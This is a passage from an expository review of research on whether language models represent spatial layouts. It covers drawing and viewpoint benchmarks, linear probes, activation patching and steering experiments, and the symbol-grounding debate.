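Researchers were asking models to draw well before these studies. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma and colleagues had models draw by writing code, and found that they could improve their drawings when prompted in text to correct them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LTD-Bench*, brought the method closer to letterforms. The easiest of their 183 tasks ask for a letter as a grid of ones and zeros, such as an H with three rows and three columns:

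```
1 0 1
1 1 1
1 0 1
```

In other tasks, models have to write code that draws a letter with curves, without a ready-made font. They also have to identify letters from grids and from drawing code.

Models were much better at drawing letters on grids than at reading them, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. GPT-4.1-mini drew 85% of the letters acceptably but identified only 39%. DeepSeek-V3, which is text-trained, drew 72% and identified 36%. Familiarity may explain the difference, because grids for letters are common in programming tutorials and in code for simple displays. A model may therefore be able to recall an H, whereas nobody has written down most of Huang and colleagues' arrangements. Reading a grid also requires a model to recover the vertical lines from separate rows. The marking may also have favoured drawings, since a judge can accept a crude letter but an identification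 is either right or wrong.

DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained to write reasoning tokens, identified 69% of the letters in grids. Across all tasks, its advantage over V3 was much larger for identifying (74% against 50%) than for drawing (73% against 65%). This may be because reasoning tokens help a model go through a grid row by row and note where the 1s line up. Planning a drawing in words may help less when the model already remembers the pattern.

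DeepSeek-R1 also had the highest overall score, 71.5%, ahead of the multimodal GPT-4.1-mini at 64.4% and GPT-4o at 52.2%. Its results are fairly strong evidence that a model can learn the shapes of ordinary letters from text and code. It identified 78% of the letters drawn by code, which requires somehow connecting curves and coordinates to a letter. But its training data could have included similar code. Testing it on mirrored or altered letters would show whether it can work out a shape instead of recalling it.

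### From a list of lines to a drawing

A model can check a figure for an Euler path from a list of its lines, without knowing where any point goes. But to draw the figure without crossings, the model has to choose the points' positions. *PlanarBench* (Nikitin and Kravchenko, 2026) tested 91 models and settings on this drawing task, using 199 figures with up to seven points. Every figure can be drawn with straight lines that don't cross, and the models had to draw them that way using keyboard characters.

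The house without its roof shows what is involved. Its six lines join every pair of the four corners, and in the usual drawing the diagonals cross. Moving one corner inside the triangle formed by the others removes the crossing:

```
1 = (0,0)   2 = (8,0)   3 = (4,6)   4 = (4,2)
```

Point 4 is now inside the triangle, and straight lines join it to the other three points without touching anything else. The figure is easy to describe in coordinates but awkward to draw in characters. The line from point 1 to point 4 rises one unit for every two across, and no keyboard character has that slope. Nikitin and Kravchenko acknowledge this problem in such figures. They gave partial credit when the points were well placed or when the right points were connected by bent lines.

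GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 159.5 out of 199. Some models scored much higher with reasoning tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is multimodal, rose from 39.5 to 95.5, and Moonshot's K2, which is text-trained, rose from 25 to 78. GPT-5 did no better on its high setting than on its default one.

The number of lines predicted difficulty much better than the number of points. Average scores across all the models fell from 55% on figures with four lines to under 2% on figures with eleven. Nikitin and Kravchenko suggest that each line restricts where the others can go, so a model has to satisfy more requirements at once as lines are added. They also point out a simpler explanation, which is that the chances of error on each line compound. If a model drew each line correctly 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it would get a six-line figure entirely right about 74% of the time and a twelve-line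 figure about 54% of the time.

They describe figures with eleven or twelve lines as close to a hard limit for the models of the time, but the average includes dozens of small and old models. Only 130 of the figures have eight lines or fewer, so GPT-5.2 Pro must have earned at least 29.5 of its points on the 69 figures with nine or more, where the average model earned about 6% of the available points. Newer models have probably raised the limit further, as they have on the visual One Stroke puzzles in *MindTopo*.

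### What a model does with its drafts

Reasoning tokens let a model sketch, look for mistakes and try again. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, read the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 produced while drawing objects and physical scenes in keyboard characters, and found that it rarely improved a draft. More often it threw the draft away and started again, or gave up sketching and continued in words. The final drawing often didn't match the earlier drafts.

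On physical scenes, the model sometimes wrote thousands of tokens of equations without sketching anything. Marjanović and colleagues take this as a sign that it was not relying on an internal model of the world. That inference seems too quick, since equations can represent a moving ball, just as coordinates can represent a turned D. The mismatch between drafts and final drawings is more telling, because if the final drawing doesn't follow from the working, the working probably didn't determine it.

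The output format may also be at fault. Marjanović and colleagues note that a model has to produce a drawing made of text characters one symbol at a time, row by row, and might have a coherent layout that it cannot express this way. Text-trained models do much better with other kinds of output. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026), all eight models tested could turn a fully specified layout into drawing code with few mistakes.

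### Changing the point of view

Some spatial tasks are hard even though they require no drawing. Suppose a person faces north with a lamp to the east, on their right. If they turn to face east, the lamp is straight ahead. The room hasn't changed, but every "left" and "right" has to be worked out again.

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. The models did far worse on questions about viewpoint than on facts stated in the description. Wherever a model recalled more than 40% of the basic facts in a language, its viewpoint score was less than half its recall score. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on recall and roughly 25% on viewpoint. GPT-4o, which is multimodal, scored 32.4% on viewpoint in English but 93.3% on producing a structured list of the objects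 and what contained them. Changing viewpoint requires a calculation for every object, whereas the list can be copied from the description.

Step-by-step reasoning should help with such calculations. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score by 32 percentage points but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller text-trained model, by 16. A model that often makes mistakes in its working may do better with a quick guess. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have guessed on one type of viewpoint question, which has only two possible answers. It was right 90% of the time in English and 0 to 3% of the time in most other languages.

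Pan and colleagues also gave the test to a small number of people, who scored 0% on viewpoint in all eight languages. They attribute this to the limits of working memory and suggest that the models' drop has the same cause. This explanation is hard to accept for the models, because the whole description stays in the prompt. The human score is also strange, because people should get some answers right by chance. The hardest questions may have been unclear or the marking too strict, in which case the models' viewpoint scores would also be too low.

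## Is there a spatial representation inside, and does the model use it?

A model's activations for "The cup is above the box" differ from its activations for "The cup is below the box". If the model forms a layout of the scene, part of this difference should reflect where the cup is. But the activations would differ even without a layout, because the sentences contain different words. Researchers therefore have to find out what the difference represents and whether the model's answer depends on it.

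### Linear probes

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. A model works through a text in stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of activations h₁, h₂, … hₙ for every token. The probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Suppose each list had only three numbers (real lists have thousands), and the last word produced (3, 1, 5) in the sentence with "above" and (1, 1, 4) in the one with "below". If the weights are 1, −2 and 0, and b is 0, the scores are 1 and −1, so a positive score can stand for "above". If a new sentence produced (4, 1, 2), its score would be 2 and the probe would predict "above". A program finds the weights by minimizing the squared difference between the scores and the correct labels over many examples.

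*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes to a method neuroscientists use to infer from brain scans what a person's brain is representing. Each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read each of a model's activations exactly.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so researchers have to test it on examples it wasn't trained on. They can also train a second probe on shuffled labels to measure how well it does when there is nothing to find. A text baseline is a stricter comparison because it predicts the labels from the words of the prompt alone, without the activations.

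Whether probe results suggest an internal representation can depend on the baseline. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had the text-trained model Qwen3-8B manage files while a background program switched their locks on and off. Their probes identified whether a file was locked 79% of the time, but a text baseline reached 77%, so the probes found little more than could be learned from the words in the prompt. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 49%, and that comparison alone would have suggested that the model kept an internal record of the locks.

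### Changing the activations

Even a probe that easily beats its text baseline shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers need a causal intervention. The most common kind is activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "above" and "below", and save the activations from the second run. They then repeat the first run, replace the activations in one place with the saved ones, and measure how far the answer moves:

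effect = (patched − first) / (second − first)

Each term is the model's score for the answer "above" minus its score for "below". If that difference is 4 for the first prompt, −4 for the second and −2 after patching, the effect is 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference, and 1 means it changed it as much as switching to the second prompt would.

Mouseli and Moayedi used patching to show that a model may hardly use the pattern a probe decodes. When they asked the model whether a file was locked, a probe on the final token could distinguish locked from unlocked almost perfectly. But changing the activations only along the direction given by the probe's weights had an effect of at most 0.02. Changing them along a different direction, found by averaging the differences between matched pairs of prompts, had nearly the full effect. The probe had evidently found a pattern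 that accompanies the lock's state but hardly influences the answer.

Patching can also mislead. Activations near the last layer already encode the word the model is about to write, so patching them will change the answer whether or not the model ever represented a layout.

### From Othello boards to maps of the world

The best-known evidence that a model can build a layout comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves from written lists of earlier moves. A move can turn over several of the opponent's discs, so a player has to work out the state of the board from the list. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts the results of this study and two others. Li's group reported in 2023 that Othello-GPT had a representation of the board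 that affected its predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in the same year that a linear probe could read this representation. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported similar linear representations of space and time in models trained on ordinary text.

A model can store a map of the world, though, because the map is the same in every prompt. Paris is always north of Madrid, so a model can learn the two positions once and reuse them. Even simple text statistics contain some of this information. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2009 and 2012 which found that patterns in how words occur together reflect geography. But a board position, or the position of a cup relative to a box, holds only for one prompt, so the model has to build the layout as it reads. Rotating a D or finding a route through an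 altered figure requires a temporary layout of this kind.

Othello-GPT builds an internal layout of the board, but it was trained on only one game. Small models trained only on mazes do something similar. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers could read a maze's connections from the activations at a single token. General-purpose models are less consistent. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is multimodal, solved 86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 34% when it showed the maze as rows of characters. A model that built the same layout from both formats should solve about as many mazes either way. But Gemini may have misread the rows, and Li and colleagues did not examine its activations.

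### Directions for "above" and "left"

Tehenan and colleagues looked for a temporary layout in Llama 3.2 3B, a text-trained model. They wrote short descriptions using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes recovered the relation from the model's activations almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the prompt states it. They also tested whether the activation directions for the six relations are arranged relative to each other as they are in real space.

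In space, "below" is the reverse of "above", and "above and to the right" is the sum of "above" and "right". To test whether the model's internal directions for these words follow the same rules, the researchers measured the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In one of the later layers, "left" was almost exactly the reverse of "right", with a cosine of 0.96 between "left" and the reversed "right". The same comparison gave 0.45 for "above" and "below" and only 0.11 for "in front" and "behind".

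The fit was much better in just the few dimensions where the relations differed most. There, all three pairs of opposites matched at 0.98 or more. Diagonal relations such as "above and to the right" matched the sum of their parts at 0.99 on average, up from about 0.40 in the original space.

Both numbers are correct, but they support different claims. Llama's lists contain 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large have a cosine very close to 0, so 0.40 reflects a real relationship. But the predicted sum accounts for only about 16% of the squared length of the actual direction (0.40 squared). Reducing the space discards most of the rest and also makes a good match easier to get, because the cosine between two random directions in three dimensions averages 0.5, ignoring its sign. The result is good evidence that Llama's activations contain a small, orderly component for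 these relations, but it does not show that the full representation of a scene is organized like space.

Activations that recorded only which words had appeared would also add up roughly as predicted, because a prompt about a diagonal position contains the words for both directions. A stricter test would use relations that the model has to infer. For example, a prompt could state that the cup is above the table and the book is to the left of the cup, leaving the model to infer that the book is up and to the left of the table.

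Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They steered the model by adding one of the directions to the activations at the last token, and asked where the object was. The model named the steered direction in 446 of 600 cases: every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times out of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind".

The directions clearly influence the output. But if adding the "above" direction makes the model write "above", the addition may have changed the object's position in a layout or only made that word more likely. Asking a question that has a different word as its answer would help distinguish these two explanations. If steering has moved the cup above the table in the model's layout, the model should answer "the table" when asked which of the two is lower.

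### Relations and headings that the prompt leaves out

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used problems whose answers the model had to infer. In some, the model had to work out how the first and last objects in a chain of relations were related. In others, it had to work out a person's final direction after a series of turns, or a point's final position after a series of movement commands. The two models in the table are text-trained and had to answer in a single token, without reasoning tokens. The figures are for English prompts. R², or explained variance, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

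| What the model had to work out | Qwen2.5-7B, answers right | Qwen2.5-7B, probe R² | Llama 3 8B, answers right | Llama 3 8B, probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation at the end of a chain | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Heading after several turns | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Position after several moves | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

Llama's results show why decoding spatial information from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model uses it. The probe decoded relations and positions as well from Llama as from Qwen, but Llama answered almost no questions correctly. Guessing would have scored higher on these multiple-choice questions, so the most likely explanation is that Llama didn't give its answers in the required form. Even so, nobody could have predicted its answers from the probe.

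The main results also lack a text baseline, which matters more than usual here because a linear probe could get part of the answer just by counting words. Each "left" in a chain makes it more likely that the last object is to the left of the first. Counting works badly for headings, because four left turns leave a person facing the way they started. A word count would therefore produce roughly the pattern in the table, with some success on relations and positions and none on headings.

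The interventions are better evidence. When An and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen's middle layers with those from a problem with different positions, its answers shifted toward that problem's answer. Doing the same in the last layers had little effect, so the shift did not come from swapping in a finished answer.

They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on the position problems by 14.5%, while removing other features made almost no difference. Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features were shared between the kinds of problem, so Qwen seems to have separate methods for them rather than one layout for all of them.

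Headings were also a problem in a study of viewpoint, which Pan and colleagues had found hard for models in their written household scenes. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models descriptions such as seeing a lamp, turning right, seeing a plant and turning left, then asked what was in view. They probed LLaMA2-7B, which is text-trained, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is multimodal but received only text. In most layers, the probes identified each turn more than 99% of the time. They were much less accurate for the direction the person faced after the turn, though more accurate for Qwen than for LLaMA.

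Yang and colleagues then replaced the activations of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, with those from a prompt in which the last turn was in the opposite direction. In Qwen, only a few heads mattered, nearly all in the last eight of its 28 layers. One attended to every object that could be the answer, and others attended to the object the model chose. Another attended to the word "unknown", the correct reply for a direction the person has never faced. Disabling that head cut the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%.

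The paper concludes that the model represents the direction but fails to connect it with the object seen there. The patching only partly supports this, because it shows which heads select an answer but not that those heads receive a usable direction. Even the probes had trouble finding one, so the model may not represent the direction well enough to connect it with anything.

### A map of a grid

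Arghal and colleagues looked for an internal map of a whole scene. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a text-trained model, a grid of characters showing walls, open cells, its own position and a goal, and asked for one move at a time. Their probe took a cell's coordinates and the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and predicted what the cell contained. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% to 76% of cells. Its predictions for the model's position and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on 15 by 15 grids, but it recovered the walls poorly.

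A linear probe scored only 39%, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But this probe would have failed even if the model had stored the goal's coordinates linearly. It adds separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates, so the activations can't change how it ranks the cells, and it would pick the same cell as the most likely goal location in every grid.

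It is less clear whether the model uses the map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, but about 87% were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicts its behavior better. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests the model may sometimes act on a mistaken map, but with only four possible moves, some of that agreement must be chance.

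Patching did not settle whether the model uses the representation the probe found. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in a single layer at the tokens the probe had used, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and patching every layer just before the answer is close to replacing the answer itself.

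The accuracy of reading the map from the model's activations also fell from 75% to 60% after the model had written its reasoning tokens, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. This makes sense if the model needs the map to choose a route and then needs only the next step. The grid also stays in the prompt, so the model can look up cells as needed and has little need for a complete copy in its activations.

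### Copying a layout and composing one

AM-Bench was designed to separate deciding where things go in a drawing from turning a fully specified layout into code. Nedungadi and colleagues used it to show that models could write the code when given such a layout. The benchmark tests eight text-trained models, which draw by writing short programs that color the cells of a 24-by-24 grid, using six commands for shapes such as rectangles and circles.

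In the translation task, the prompt gives the position, size and color of every shape without naming the subject, so "a red sun" becomes a red circle with a stated center and radius. The score for each shape is the area that the drawn and correct versions share, divided by the total area they cover. If a model draws a 4-by-4 square one column too far to the right, the two versions share 12 cells and together cover 20, for a score of 0.6, which is the pass mark. Random placement scored 0.07 on average, and 98.1% of the models' attempts passed.

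In the layout task, the prompt names an object or a simple scene and leaves most of the arrangement to the tested model. Two other multimodal models judged the drawings, rating them from 0 to 5. The table shows the stricter judge's ratings. The last column shows how much those ratings rose when the tested models wrote SVG instead of the benchmark's own commands.

| Text-trained model | Translation (0 to 1) | Layout (0 to 5) | Gain from SVG |
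|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.993 | 3.57 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.994 | 3.44 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.995 | 3.30 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.992 | 2.92 | 0.26 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.991 | 2.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.980 | 2.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 2.03 | 0.51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.984 | 1.75 | 0.76 |

CodeLlama came last on layouts even though it translated nearly as well as the best models, so an inability to write the code can't explain its low score. The second judge gave scores about a point higher than the first but ranked the eight models in the same order. Two people also compared 350 pairs of drawings. In 74 of those pairs, both people preferred the same drawing and the first judge also had a preference. The judge agreed with them on 61.

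However, the layout score measures more than layout, because the judges rated shapes, colors, completeness and overall match as well as spatial accuracy. The stricter judge's average ratings for shapes and spatial accuracy differed by only 0.04, and a model that hasn't learned what a cat looks like would lose points on both. CodeLlama also left the canvas almost entirely one color in 12% to 27% of its attempts, depending on the type of prompt, which is a different failure from misplacing objects.

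The gain from SVG averaged 0.37 points. Nedungadi and colleagues redrew the SVG pictures on the same coarse grid before scoring them, so smoother lines don't explain the gain. They suggest that familiarity does, since models see a lot of SVG in training and had never seen the benchmark's commands. The weakest models gained most, and SVG closes roughly a third of the gap between GLM-4 32B and CodeLlama. Some of the apparent weakness in spatial ability is therefore difficulty with an unfamiliar medium. But SVG also makes it easier for models to recall drawings from their training data, so the higher scores don't necessarily measure spatial ability more accurately.

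### The layout that all the models share

Nedungadi and colleagues tested whether a model has a layout before it starts drawing. They recorded its activations after it had read a prompt but before it had written any code. They then divided the canvas into a 6-by-6 grid and trained a linear probe to predict from them how often the model's drawings for that prompt would fill each square. For all eight models, the probe did better than a baseline based on the words in the prompt, by an average of 0.164 in R².

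For GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, they then split the target into a shared part, which was the average layout of the other seven models, and a specific part, which was how the model's own drawings differed from that average. For example, if every model put a house on top of a hill but GLM usually put the house to the left of center, the house's placement on the hill would belong to the shared part and its offset to the specific part. The probes explained 55% and 57% of the variance in the shared part, compared with 29% for the text baseline, and essentially none of the variance in the specific part.

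Random variation between drawings can't explain this. Half of each model's drawings predicted the specific part of the other half with a reliability of 0.88 for GLM and 0.94 for Gemma. So each model has consistent preferences of its own, but the probes could not find them in advance. The model may determine these details only as it writes, or it may already represent them in a form that a linear probe trained on at most 145 prompts can't detect.

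Even the shared part may not be a layout in the full sense. Activations represent what a prompt means, so a probe trained on examples that mention only "sun" can learn that things in the sky tend to fill the upper squares and apply this to "moon", which the text baseline can't do. A simple average of word meanings did no better than the text baseline, so the probe must be using something the model works out from the whole prompt. That could be a rough layout, or a richer description of the scene from which the probe itself predicts the layout.

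### Moving a shape the model has already drawn

Nedungadi and colleagues also tested whether the same two models respond to positions while they draw. They took a model's own program, cut it off after the first drawing command and added the model's next command, either unchanged or with new coordinates. For a white square with a red circle inside it, the two versions might look like this:

```
Unchanged
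canvas.rect(6, 3, 12, 12, "white")
canvas.circle(12, 9, 3, "red")

Moved
canvas.rect(6, 3, 12, 12, "white")
canvas.circle(12, 19, 3, "red")
```

The numbers give the top row, left column, height and width of a rectangle, or the center row, center column and radius of a circle. The change moves the circle ten columns to the right, outside the square. The model then continued the program.

The clearest results came from pictures that the model had originally finished at this point. GLM drew something more 43.8% of the time when the command was unchanged and 84.6% of the time when the shape was moved to an area the original picture had left empty. For Gemma, the rate rose from 2.5% to 41.2%. Smaller moves, typically of four cells instead of nine, raised the rates by only 8 and 16 percentage points. Only digits in the code had changed, so whether the model stops must depend partly on the coordinates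 already written.

This shows that the models respond to the state of the drawing as the code records it. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models compose a picture step by step instead of carrying out a fixed plan. But they also reason that a model with a plan should treat a moved shape as an error to correct, and by that standard the extra drawing could be evidence for a plan. The models' drawings don't resolve this, because Gemma was more likely to draw in the place the shape had left, as if repairing the picture, while GLM was less likely to.

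A less spatial explanation is also possible. A model may be less likely to stop after any unlikely line of code, whatever the line draws, and a circle at column 19 is an unlikely next command. Larger moves would generally be less likely too, so the difference between large and small moves doesn't rule this out. Moving a shape to an equally unlikely position that still fits the prompt would test this explanation.

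The experiment edited the code, not the activations, so it can't show whether the shared layout that the probes found affects the drawing. To test that, researchers would have to alter the layout in the activations, for example by moving the hill from the bottom of the canvas to the top, and see whether the drawing changed to match.

A model can use the text it writes as a working representation. In the file-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different state. The model acted on that reasoning even when it contradicted the history in the prompt. Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length removed its benefit. This task isn't spatial, but the same kind of swap in a spatial task would show whether a model relies on the coordinates it writes down.

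### Features for eyes and smiles

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on what models represent when they read a drawing. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5, a multimodal model, faces made of keyboard characters and faces written in SVG, with every label removed. One feature was active at the eyes in both kinds of drawing and in sentences about eyes in several languages.

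The feature responded to an eye's surroundings as well as its shape. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but one that followed a few characters forming the top of a head did. An SVG circle activated it only if the code had already drawn a larger circle for the face. So the model had combined at least some information about how the parts were arranged.

The order of the code mattered too. In an SVG dog drawn by a person, the circle for the nose came before the eyes and activated no nose feature. When the researchers moved the circle's code after the eyes, it activated one. This is expected because the model reads from beginning to end, so it can't use later parts of the face to identify an earlier circle as a nose. The activations at a given shape therefore represent the drawing so far, which may be very different from the finished picture.

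The researchers also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, another multimodal model, while it drew. They gave it the code for a smiling face and asked for something similar. In that code, the mouth is a curve with both ends 60 units from the top and a third point, at 80 units, that pulls the middle down. Steering against a "smile" feature produced a frown, and steering half as strongly produced a straight mouth. The model had to bend the curve the other way to draw the frown, so a feature found in ordinary sentences about smiling can control the geometry of a drawing.

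Anthropic leaves open how far a model "pictures, plans, and then draws an image". The features in these experiments mostly represent kinds of parts, such as eyes or smiles. The model could produce a frown by recalling typical code for frowning faces, without working out where the mouth is relative to anything else.

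## Does spatial knowledge need perception, and do images or drawing tools supply it?

A text-trained model can have a rough layout of a scene in its activations without ever having seen or handled anything. Some philosophers and linguists argue that such a model cannot know what "above" means, however well it uses the word, because it lacks grounding, the connection of words to what they stand for through perception or action.

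### The grounding argument

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applies the argument to language models. It defines meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In its best-known example, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two stranded islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful reply because it has never connected the word "stick"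 with actual sticks.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Knowing what a word means includes connecting it with something outside language.
2. Text contains words and their relations to other words, but not the things outside language.
3. Relations among words cannot supply the connection.
4. Therefore, a text-trained model cannot learn what words mean.

Meaning plausibly depends on more than language, at least for a word like "left". Someone who used "left" correctly in every sentence but could not tell which hand was their left would be missing part of its meaning. Text doesn't contain the objects it describes, but people wrote much of it while looking at them, so patterns in the text partly reflect patterns in the objects.

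The claim that relations among words cannot supply the connection is strictly correct. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, every relation among the words would survive, so nothing in the text could determine which side of the body "left" refers to. But the swap would leave most spatial questions as easy as before. If the lamp is to the left of the cup and the cup is to the left of the box, then the lamp is to the left of the box, whichever side "left" names. Similarly, a capital R has the same number of loose ends when mirrored. The missing connection matters when a model has to work with a picture, a pen or a robot's arm, but many questions about spatial procedures can be asked and answered entirely in words.

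Bender and Koller also use their example to predict that a system trained on text will be unable to write some things, such as sensible advice about weapons made of sticks. Text-trained models now give such advice, which counts against the prediction, although they learn from far more text than two islanders could exchange. Bender and Koller may still be right about meaning.

Harnad's own theory allows some words to be learned from other words. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and then hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognize a zebra without having seen one. So the practical question is how many words must be connected directly to perception before the rest can be learned from descriptions.

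### Structure without perception

Color is a good test of whether relations among words preserve the structure of what people perceive, because scientists have measured that structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained models arrange color words with a color space in which distances approximate the differences people see, so that orange is closer to red than to blue. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colors than for cool ones.

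In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how easily a model can connect the relations it has learned between spatial words with something new. They wrote small grids as text, labeled a few positions with words such as "left", and asked for the words that described other positions. Small models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could often name directions that the examples had not included. If a model already has "left" and "right" as opposites, one labeled example is enough to establish which direction each word refers to. Because the grids were still text, the experiment shows how a model might connect words with a world, not that it has done so.

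### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind can show how much someone can learn about appearance without sight. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and color, working from the animals' names. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except color.

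The pattern of disagreements between blind and sighted people suggested that blind people worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was. They might reason, for example, that a bat has the skin of a mouse and the shape of a bird. If they had mainly remembered descriptions they had heard, they should have done best on color, which sighted people found easiest to describe, but the groups disagreed most about color.

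GPT-3.5 seems to have done something similar when it named the first part of a Chinese character based on the character's meaning. This kind of inference works when the type of thing determines its shape, but it won't help with an arbitrary detail, such as where the leg of an R begins in a particular typeface.

As with mental rotation by touch, these results don't show that language alone is enough, because people born blind can also feel the shapes of pets and toys. Color is a better test because nobody can feel it, and people born blind, who can learn about it only through language, had a clear gap in their knowledge of it.

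Touch doesn't supply everything that sight does, either. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested five young people soon after surgery gave them useful sight. They could tell shapes apart by touch and by sight, but at first they could hardly match a shape they saw with one they had felt. Those who came back for further tests had improved greatly within days or months. Someone who knows a structure through one sense evidently still has to learn to recognize it through a new one, but can learn this quickly.

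### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models with people more broadly in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They asked models to rate 4,442 words on the same scales people had used in two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each sense and how much they act on it with body parts such as the hands or feet.

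The models' ratings resembled people's most closely on qualities that don't involve the senses or movement, less closely on sensory qualities, and least closely on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which are multimodal, came closer to people's ratings on visual qualities than the text-trained GPT-3.5 and PaLM did.

This supports the view that text carries less information about perception and action than about other things, and that images supply some of what is missing. But GPT-4 was also stronger than GPT-3.5 in general, so training on images may not explain the whole improvement. The scales also measure something other than spatial knowledge. For example, a model can be wrong about how much people use their feet when they encounter a ladder and still be right that the rungs join the two sides.

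### Drawing with code

Developers can add to what text provides in three ways. They can train a model on images, which affects what it has learned before a question arrives. They can give it pictures or a drawing tool while it works, which leaves the model unchanged but gives it something new to inspect. Or they can build a store of positions and shapes into the model, which changes the format in which it keeps track of a scene.

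In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024) reported an early success with a tool. They asked the multimodal model GPT-4o which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line that touches its right side and goes down. The answer is q, but GPT-4o chose b. When they sampled its answers with randomness, it chose among b, d, p and q, which all have a circle and a line, so it had identified the right parts but not their arrangement.

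Menon and colleagues then told GPT-4o to write a drawing program, ran the program and gave the model the resulting picture. The program drew this:

```
circle:  center (0,0), radius 50
line:    from (50,0) to (50,-100)
```

The line starts at the circle's right edge and runs downward, so the picture shows a q, which GPT-4o recognized. The picture was not strictly necessary, because the numbers determine the answer. A positive 50 puts the line on the right, which leaves d and q, and a drop to −100 rules out d. But the picture let the model use its practice at recognizing letters instead of working through the four possibilities.

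The method also helped with digits, words and Japanese characters drawn with keyboard symbols, and with directions for moving around maps of various shapes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task for GPT-4o | Answer at once | Reason in words | Draw with code, then look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in character art | 19.6 | 21.6 | 66.0 |
| Words in character art | 24.8 | 27.2 | 66.4 |
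| Japanese characters in character art | 1.1 | 1.1 | 73.8 |
| Route on a hexagonal map | 3 | 8 | 61 |
| Route on a square map | 68 | 98 | 50 |

The square map is the exception because GPT-4o could already do the calculation in words. Each step changes one coordinate by one, and people have written a lot about square grids. Drawing added a chance of error.

The difference is sharper when the scores for words in character art are split by style. Without drawing, GPT-4o solved only words in styles that contain the answer's own letters, such as an H built out of small Hs, and got none right in the other three styles.

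An image does not always help, though. When Menon and colleagues turned the character art into an image, accuracy on words was 22.0%, slightly lower than with text. GPT-4o seemed to read the small characters and miss the large shape they formed. When it wrote its own program, it could draw the word more clearly, such as by filling in squares. Most of the remaining errors on digits came from misreading drawings that a person could easily read.

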